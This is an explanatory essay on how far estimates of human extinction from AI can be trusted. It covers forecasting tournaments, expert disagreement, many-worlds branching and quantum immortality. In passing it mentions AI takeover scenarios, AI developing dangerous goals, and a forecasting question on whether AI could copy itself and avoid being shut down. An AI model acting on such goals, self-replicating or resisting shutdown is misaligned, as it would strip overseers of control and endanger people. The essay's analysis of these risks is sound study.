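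A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If warnings of near-certain death are false, they mislead these people, as would climate activists' claims that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Matolcsi makes a similar complaint about Soares and Yudkowsky. He thinks people who care only about humanity's cosmic potential should admit it, and stop talking about children dying if they regard that as an afterthought.

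Soares rejects the charge. He thinks most people would find on reflection that they want more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He also means the warning literally. He thinks it unlikely that an AI would leave humanity alive but confined to the solar system, and he doesn't count it as survival if the AI replaces people with imitations that better suit its tastes.

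## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die if AI takes over, and Levin expects about 89% to die. Nobody can check either figure against past takeovers, because there have been none. Most other estimates of the risk from AI have the same problem. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Researchers have spent several years trying to learn whether some people's guesses deserve more trust than others'.

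### What could support a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say a forecaster could convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of being right about other things.

Insurers rely on past cases, such as how often similar drivers have crashed. If comparing against a different group of drivers changes the estimate by 20%, it is still accurate enough for their purposes. Estimates of the risk from asteroids combine past cases with theory. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as they get bigger, and data from nuclear tests help scientists work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

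Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI have no such support. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's averages run from 0.005% to 6.7% depending on the comparison. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology. That is a good reason to ignore Freitas-Groff's figure of 0.07%, which he extrapolated from today's incidents.

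There is no tested theory of AI catastrophe either. Carlsmith's six premises somewhat resemble one, but every probability he multiplied was his own judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the risk into parts. It has four, and calls putting numbers on them "a daunting task". It chooses numbers that fit the totals experts have already given, so those numbers can't be evidence for the totals.

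A forecaster's good record on other subjects may not be a reason to trust their estimate for AGI. If someone who is good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical difficulty. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower and otherwise does the same, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, and under another about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

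This is too pessimistic. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and 99% of those questions are about events likely enough that both forecasters report the true probability. If both instead answered the same thousand questions, about events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, about five of the events would happen, but the exaggerating forecaster's answers would imply ten. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two apart. A harder problem is that a good record on rare floods or coups may be weak evidence of accuracy about AI.

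Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published risk estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so unsure forecasters have a reason to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule in politics, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

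The essay's conclusion is only about public policy. Its authors don't object to academics forecasting extinction, but they don't want governments to restrict AI development because of such forecasts. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader pointed out that the essay also says restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

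Another reader pointed out that there is no obvious way to leave safety efforts out of an estimate of the risk from AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful. Christiano had this problem when he tried to say how likely a takeover would be if nobody tried to prevent one. An estimate of the risk from asteroids can leave out efforts to divert them, which shows how much those efforts are needed.

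### Why people still use numbers

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and, before that, for the Forecasting Research Institute. Hickman argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that words such as "negligible" are worse than numbers because people understand such words so differently.

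Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers have the same fault. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. But they could see this disagreement only because Khan gave a number. If she had just said she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them.

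Putting numbers on beliefs can also make it easier to see when they don't fit together. In one of Hickman's examples, somebody puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the total at least one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but nobody could have found it if the person had just called extinction "very unlikely".

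Hickman also describes forecasts made before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An article in *Foreign Policy* in December 2021 said that Russia probably wouldn't attack, and one published by Al Jazeera in February 2022 said that it wouldn't. Metaculus users gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Metaculus users did impressively well, but they had many earlier wars to learn from and fresh news every day. Nuclear war is a closer comparison to AGI. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge which actions would make another more likely.

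### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. Over four stages, they forecast on their own and then worked in teams to improve their forecasts and explanations.

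The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it paid for persuasive explanations and for accurate guesses about what other participants would say. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
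| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Anything causes human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Anything kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

The experts in the first row are the AI experts. They disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. "Extinction" here meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

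In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find it puzzling that participants failed to persuade each other if they were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

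Participants also gave more ordinary explanations. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant doubted that written comments were a good way to settle such a complicated question. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who remained may have been unusual.

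People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is, rather than about AI specifically. Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every kind of extinction. That could be a sign of good judgement, but it is also easier to guess what most people think if you hold similar views.

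Scott Alexander considered whether to defer to the results in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He noted that the two groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, such as on global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. One would expect this from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which had been 33%, to 20–25%. He went no lower because he found the sceptics' arguments in McCluskey's account poor.

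### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that the answer format greatly affected their estimates. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The wording may not be the only cause, because people who answered in odds had also seen examples of very unlikely events. One reader of the announcement suggested testing this by showing some people familiar odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss, and others tiny percentages, such as the chance of dying from lightning. Either way, many respondents can't have had a definite probability in mind. They probably meant something like "possible but very unlikely" and chose a number that seemed to fit the scale they were given.

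It isn't clear how much this affects experts. A member of the institute's staff thought it would affect them less, since most had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. The tournament's reading material on AI risk may also have influenced participants' estimates, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%.

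### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate than a typical member's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

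Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, the experts had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

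Accuracy on the short-range questions is weak evidence that the experts' 3% for extinction is also nearer the truth. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

This doesn't show that knowledge of AI is useless for judging the danger. Many of the questions were about things like hydrogen prices, which have little to do with AI. The AI results are more relevant, but there are only four, and a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could make all four forecasts inaccurate.

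### Being wrong about speed

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

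Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

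Some forecasts were close to correct. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath test at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

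According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they share humans' weakness at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In tests about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems were also much worse at conditional questions. Estimating the chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence means answering a conditional question about AI, so both weaknesses apply.

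A forecaster who misjudged how fast AI would advance may still have judged its danger correctly. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction by 2100 only a 1% chance even assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. Certainty about AGI would therefore have moved their median only about a quarter of the way from 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%. Moving further would have required them to change their minds about what AGI would do and whether people could control it. Predicting the speed of AI correctly doesn't settle those questions either. People who run AI companies have given estimates ranging from close to zero (LeCun) to 25% (Amodei).

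The speed of progress still matters because it determines how long people have to prepare. On the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert thought a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who was reassured in 2022 by the belief that AGI was many decades away should be more worried now, to the extent that their optimism depended on having plenty of time.

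### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament covered so many subjects that participants may not have had time to understand each other. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with only one subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and arguing with 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

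At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the other side's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

The worried experts and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at over 95% of economically important mental work. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The groups also disagreed about how often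 AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried experts gave 40%. So a large part of the gap between 0.12% and 20% comes from the deadline and from counting only the worst outcomes. Quoted alone, the sceptics' low figure can give a misleading impression of how much harm they thought AI might eventually do.

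The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions should close only about 5% of the gap between the estimates. Sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world before they took theoretical arguments seriously. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to what they asked for than anything available in 2023.

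Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The worried experts also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the study thought their trust in such arguments might result from the position they were defending, since people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to history.

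The study had only twenty-two participants, and the worried experts came through referrals from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Its medians therefore can't be taken as the views of experts in general. But the study is good evidence that intelligent people can understand each other's arguments about AI and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

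### Ignorance, values or predictions

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that experts disagree partly because some of them know little about AI safety. The AI experts who knew least about its central ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises the survey as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

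As in the 2023 survey of researchers, learning about the risk may make people worry, or people who already worry may choose to learn about it. The sceptics in the institute's study read the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their minds, so ignorance can't explain their scepticism. Teaching busy engineers the standard arguments probably wouldn't turn all of them into pessimists.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break down the arguments into individual premises. They then looked for premises that were incompatible between optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, leaving out any conflict that followed from a deeper one.

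About 40% of these basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. These figures are from the September 2026 version of the paper, which first appeared in December 2025.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree mainly about whether progress will be gradual and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people developing defences along the way. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy says there would be no second chance. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping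 it free of errors for a hundred years or more.

The method may understate disagreements about values, because podcast guests often leave their values unspoken. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements in the arguments. The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample either. But the result fits the institute's study, where the two groups also disagreed mostly about how the future would unfold. If that is right, evidence could in principle settle much of the debate, but the most decisive evidence would come from building a superintelligence and observing what it did.

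### Who will keep the score

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute will also know by then whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead tend to be more worried about extinction than the rest.

Estimates of extinction will remain almost impossible to score. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score them, and if humanity is still alive in 2100, that will barely help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%. Someone who had thought those two estimates equally credible should then favour the lower one by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Survival would, however, count heavily against an estimate of 99%.

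## Does the variety of possible futures give grounds for hope?

Nobody can predict in detail how AGI will turn out, and some people find hope in that. If the future could go in an enormous number of ways, perhaps humanity survives in some of them. People discussing AI risk often confuse this thought with the idea from quantum physics that many futures will all actually happen.

### Branches and their weights

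Quantum theory often gives only probabilities for the result of an experiment. Suppose it gives result A a probability of one third and result B two thirds. On the traditional view, one result happens at random. On the many-worlds reading, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett, both happen, each in its own world with its own version of the experimenter. Lev Vaidman explains in *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) that worlds split everywhere, not only in laboratories, for example when a star explodes. Each world has one past but a great many futures, and a future branch is one of the later versions of the world that descend from the present moment.

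Vaidman gives each branch a weight, which he calls its "measure of existence". In the example, the branches with result A have a third of the weight and those with result B have two thirds. People can't perceive the weight of their own branch, and things look just as real in a branch with very little weight. But Vaidman says that experimenters should expect each result in proportion to the total weight of the branches where it happens, and should care about their future selves in the same proportion. Philosophers still argue about how to justify this rule. Anyone who follows it will act much like someone who thinks only one result happens, so believing in many worlds is no reason to change one's p(doom).

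Ignoring the branches' weights leads to absurd conclusions. If every branch counted equally, a person could double the amount of happiness in the universe by measuring an atom, because there would then be two copies of everybody.

Most physicists don't hold the many-worlds view. In a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 1,100 physicists, 15% supported it and 36% supported the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, according to Slashdot's *Physicists Disagree Wildly on What Quantum Mechanics Says About Reality*.

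### The other meaning of "worlds"

People who work on AI risk often talk about "worlds where alignment is easy". They usually mean possibilities they can't rule out, not the physical worlds of Everett's theory of quantum mechanics. When they say that a coin lands heads in 50% of worlds, they mean they are 50% confident that it will land heads. The expression probably comes from logic, where philosophers wrote about possible worlds before Everett published his theory.

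The probability you give an outcome can be very different from the share of future branches in which it happens. If a doctor has put your test result in a sealed envelope, you may think there is a 30% chance that it is positive, but the result is already on the paper, so you will read the same thing in practically all of your future branches. The difficulty of alignment may be similar, because it depends largely on how training shapes an AI's goals. If a training method produces a deadly AI in one branch, it will probably do so in most others.

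### An argument on LessWrong

A reader of the forum LessWrong asked where this "informal many-world model" came from. One commenter replied that people should stop using it because it encouraged a mistake about physics. The commenter thought it entirely possible, and was tempted to say probable, that AI research would kill everyone in every branch descending from the present. People very like us might survive in branches that split off centuries ago, but the commenter took little comfort in that.

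An opponent replied that a condition covering "every single one of the branches" is extremely hard to meet, because there are far more than billions of them. If there is any way for researchers to solve alignment at the last minute, for countries to coordinate, for an AI to end up by chance with motives that spare people, or for something to derail civilisation before it builds AGI, it very probably happens in at least one branch.

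The critic answered with the example of a computer that spends ten minutes on a calculation whose correct answer is 63. A vast number of branches appear during those ten minutes, but the computer prints 63 in every branch. If a programming mistake makes the answer 62, it prints 62 in every branch. The answer was settled when the program started, and people were unsure of it only because they hadn't seen it yet. Humanity's fate might also be settled already, by processes that nobody can now stop.

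The opponent pointed out that an event can seem never to happen if it occurs only in extremely light branches. Suppose a cosmic ray has a one in 10¹² chance of corrupting a particular part of the computer's memory, and the answer comes out wrong only if rays hit 200 such parts. The probability of a wrong answer is then one in 10²⁴⁰⁰. All the computers on Earth could run for vastly longer than the universe will last without anyone seeing such an error, but the branches where it happens still exist. Computers are also built to be predictable, whereas the Earth is full of chaotic processes that can turn tiny random events into large ones, so the opponent considered it overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives in some branches.

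The opponent was probably right about this, if the many-worlds view is correct, and the critic later conceded that it had been a bad example. But the two agreed on the more important question of where hope comes from. The critic put humanity's chance of survival at 1% or more, mostly because the situation, though it looked dire, was too complicated for anyone to be sure they understood it. That reason for hope would be just as strong if the world never branched. The opponent also thought that model uncertainty, the chance that one's theory of what AI will do is wrong, mattered much more than quantum uncertainty.

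Another commenter wrote that if there is a 99% chance of annihilation, survivors are guaranteed in 1% of worlds. The critic called this an excellent example of the mistake, because it treats all our uncertainty as uncertainty about which branch we will end up in. But humanity might die in every branch, survive in every branch, or survive in only some. We can't tell from a 99% credence in annihilation how the remaining 1% divides between the last two possibilities.

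### From "some branch" to a reason for hope

The argument for hope starts from the premise that future branches differ. Anyone who accepts the many-worlds view should grant this, but the differences may have nothing to do with survival. For example, two branches might differ only in the spin of an electron, and everyone might be dead in both.

But small differences can grow. The genes a child inherits depend partly on the random jostling of molecules, so branches that split decades ago contain different people. Random noise in the brain may change someone's decisions much sooner. These differences probably sometimes affect how a company or a government handles AI.

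Chance events may not change the outcome often enough to matter. Some results are hard to avoid because many different histories lead to them. With different inventors and weather, the industrial revolution might have come a little later or started in another town, but it is hard to imagine chance events preventing it. If many companies are racing to build superintelligence by similar methods, and those methods lead to disaster, replacing a few chief executives may only change which company causes it. Humanity would then survive only in the few branches where something very strange happened.

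Even if humanity is certain to survive in some branch, that is almost no evidence about whether it survives in most. Suppose you are unsure which of two theories about AI is right.

| Theory | Your credence | Share of branch weight in which humanity survives | Contribution to your chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is nearly hopeless | 90% | One billionth | 0.00000009% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | 10% | 80% | 8% |

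Your overall chance of survival is about 8%, nearly all of it from the second theory. But humanity survives in some branch under either theory, so you can be certain that some people will survive somewhere while expecting to die yourself.

The example also shows which discoveries should change your estimate. If you learned that the first theory allows no survivors, your chance of survival would still be 8%. But if evidence about AI raised your credence in the second theory from 10% to 20%, your chance would double to 16%. You can get such evidence from experiments on how training shapes an AI's goals, but not from counting branches.

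### How firmly is the outcome fixed?

Soares and Matolcsi argued about this while discussing Matolcsi's plan for human survivors to reward AIs that spare people. The plan works better if the branches in which people survive have a reasonable share of the total weight. Soares thought that once a group of people had come nowhere near solving alignment, the branches in which they survived would probably have less than one part in 2⁷⁵ of the weight (about one in 40 sextillion). That figure was roughly the smallest share at which survivors could still give up one star for the people who had died, not his estimate of the actual share.

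Matolcsi found it hard to believe that chance could make so little difference over, say, five years. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, and the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Many events like these could affect whether people solve alignment, even if none changes the underlying computer science.

Matolcsi also thought Soares's view was inconsistent with Soares's career. Because illness and accidents are partly a matter of chance, he guessed that in the luckiest tenth of branches, the next year would contain about four more days of work as valuable as Soares's than in a typical branch. If chance hardly affects humanity's survival, those four days hardly affect it, and nor does the rest of Soares's work that year. Soares would then do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

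Another commenter supposed that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. Whether his parents had him or a different child depended on a tiny amount of randomness at his conception, so that randomness must have changed the risk by about one in ten billion, almost four trillion times one part in 2⁷⁵. The commenter admitted that the argument was a bit messy, because it averages over different theories about AI instead of looking at the branches under a single theory.

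Soares answered that a person in a completely deterministic universe would still have reason to try to save it. The laws of physics might already determine whether governments will respond sensibly to a change in public opinion, but he didn't know which way, and his own efforts were among the things that would determine it. He also said the outcome depends far more on chance the further back one starts. Fifty years before the argument, which took place in 2024, 75 lucky coin tosses could have changed much of the population and might well have been enough to save humanity. They would almost certainly not be enough for people who could already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching. For people alive at the time of the argument, his best guess was that it would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

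The two positions are closer than they appear. Matolcsi's argument is strong for worlds in which one person's work affects the outcome, because anything that interrupts the work must then affect the outcome too. Soares's figure was about worlds that fail badly, where the work was probably never going to be enough. Soares can believe that many possible futures are like that and still work for the sake of the others.

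Whether humanity's survival will depend on luck or is already fixed but unknown should not, by itself, change anyone's estimate of how likely it is. A person who gives humanity a 30% chance should say 30% in either case.

### Splitting the timeline on purpose

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute has proposed making branches differ more from one another by letting quantum randomness decide important questions. The choice has to be important enough that a disaster in one branch doesn't imply one in the other. Choosing the colour of a house this way would achieve nothing, because the danger from AI would be almost the same in both branches.

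Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out. If all branches share the same fate, there is a 50% chance that any survive. If a decision produces two branches of equal weight whose fates are independent, there is a 25% chance that both die out, so the chance that at least one survives is 75%. In both cases, the expected share of weight that survives is 50%, and so is each person's chance of survival.

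The proposal suggests that the foundation Open Philanthropy could have used quantum randomness to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. Elon Musk once asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell a large amount of stock, and he could have used a random number instead. The organisers of the ESPR course have apparently already picked some of their students this way. One drawback is that random choices are worse on average when people have a good idea of which option is best.

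According to one reader of the proposal, such a choice would not reduce the overall risk. Suppose that either speeding up AI research or holding it back carries a 98% risk of catastrophe, the other is perfectly safe, and nobody knows which is which. Whatever people choose, the risk is 49%. If they let a quantum coin decide, half of the branch weight is certain to be safe and the other half faces the 98% risk, so the overall risk is still 49%. The coin only replaces uncertainty about the whole future with near certainty that part of it will go well and part badly.

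Some people might want that exchange. If your family were in danger, you might care a little about whether at least one of them lived, as well as how many did. But somebody who values the existence of a good branch should presumably also mind the existence of a terrible one. The same reader added that there are so many branches that some will almost certainly survive anyway, so splitting the timeline is extremely unlikely to determine whether any do. People who want to raise their own or their children's chance of survival have no reason to try it.

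### Quantum immortality

A more personal version of the hope begins with a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement decides whether the gun fires. On the many-worlds view, the player lives in one branch and dies in another. Nobody experiences being dead, so some people conclude that the player should always expect to survive. They call this quantum immortality. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, among supporters of the many-worlds view, the physicist Max Tegmark accepts the idea, while the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace reject it.

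James Miller and Alexey Turchin, who both think quantum immortality has a high chance of being true, have applied it to AI. In their thought experiment, you guess the tenth digit of pi and go to sleep. Seven coins are then tossed in a way that depends on quantum chance. You wake up only if your guess was right, which has a 10% chance, or if all seven coins landed heads, which has a one in 128 chance.

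If you wake up, ordinary reasoning gives a probability of about 93% that your guess was right, because a correct guess was much more likely than seven heads. But if you were sure beforehand that you would wake up, you could apparently have been 93% confident of your guess before going to sleep. You would have learned a digit of pi by arranging to be killed if you were wrong, which makes no sense. The digit is the same in every branch, so the coins can't affect it. If your guess was wrong, you survive only in branches where all the coins landed heads. On this way of reasoning, you should still think there is a 90% chance that your guess is wrong and the coins will save you.

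Miller and Turchin then imagine someone who expects AI to kill everyone, but gives a 10% chance to being wrong about the danger and a one in 128 chance to humanity being rescued by quantum luck. If this person is sure of surviving, which of the two should they expect? Miller and Turchin see three options:

- **Give up on the question.** People could stop estimating such probabilities, or ignore quantum immortality.
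- **Accept the strange prediction.** Being sure of survival would then be a reason to think that AI is probably not very dangerous.
- **Look for lucky events now.** Events that will help people survive later might already be more common than one would otherwise expect. One example is a growing risk of war over Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of chips and slow AI down.

They think the third option deserves serious consideration because the other two are so unsatisfactory, though they say they haven't proved that it works. Its obvious weakness is that before any catastrophe, people are alive in the doomed branches as well as the surviving ones, and all of them can read the news about Taiwan. Nobody has yet been removed from the sample, so survival can't explain what people observe today. A conflict between two large powers also has plenty of ordinary causes.

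The main objection to quantum immortality is that there is no good reason to treat death differently from any other result of an experiment. Carroll, Papineau and Wallace think a person in a branching world is in the same position as one in a single world governed by chance. Someone who plays Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers will be dead in branches that carry five sixths of the total weight, and should care about that as much as about a five in six chance of dying.

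*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* grants that this position is tenable but questions Papineau's claim that survivors learn not only that somebody survived, but also that they are the ones who did. The paper argues that after the game there is nobody else they could have been. To treat their survival as news, Papineau seems to need some deep fact about personal identity beyond a person's body and mind. Many supporters of the many-worlds view don't want to believe in such facts, since they like the theory for its simplicity.

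But the paper deals only with idealised cases in which people die as soon as the branches split. Its example is the collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and kill people before they could notice. A pandemic or an overheated planet would leave people plenty of time to find out which branch they were in. Turchin also warns that quantum immortality could be horrible, since a person might age forever without being able to die.

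Even if quantum immortality were true, it would give you reason to expect only your own survival. You might find yourself alive in a branch where everyone you knew was dead. Humanity could be gone from almost all branches, measured by weight.

### Separate routes to safety

Variety can be a good reason for hope when it means several routes to safety, such as a ban, alignment and oversight, because humanity then doesn't need any particular one to work.

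If two independent plans each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works. The arithmetic is the same as for splitting the timeline, but here each person has the full 75% chance, because people try both plans in the same world. Having several plans helps much less if one cause can defeat them all, as in the earlier example of four safeguards.

The number of separate assumptions behind the plans therefore matters more than the number of plans. Safety tests and monitoring both depend on a model being unable to hide its aims. Limits on the supply of chips depend instead on governments cooperating, and a water supply that people can run by hand depends on neither assumption.

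Variety among AI developers can instead make survival less likely, because one fatal failure may be enough to kill everyone in a branch, whereas survival in some branch requires only one success among countless attempts. If ten companies each build a superintelligence with an independent 5% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. Having ten companies would make people safer if most of them built systems that could stop the dangerous one, but if they all use the same flawed training method, those systems may have the same defect and be no help.

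## Can a minimum chance of survival, such as one percent, be defended?

The critic in the LessWrong argument about future branches wrote, "My probability that humanity will survive AI research is at least .01," and asked whether the opponent's probability was as high. The opponent didn't dispute the figure. Both thought people understand the situation too poorly to be sure everyone will die.

A one percent minimum would rule out some well-known estimates. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% referred to extinction, for example, it would imply a 0.01% chance of survival, a hundredth of the minimum. The minimum would also apply to people who have studied the case for doom carefully and can't find a mistake in it.

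### Allowing for a mistake

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for mistakes nobody has found. It addresses the opposite problem, in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. That figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Readers also have to account for the probability of catastrophe if it isn't.

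The same formula works for survival, where "sound" refers to the argument for doom:

P(survival) = P(survival if sound) × P(sound) + P(survival if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose humanity has no chance of surviving if a particular argument for doom is sound. The overall chance of survival is then the probability that the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of survival if it is.

| Chance of survival if the argument fails | Chance of failure needed for a 1% chance of survival |
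|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |

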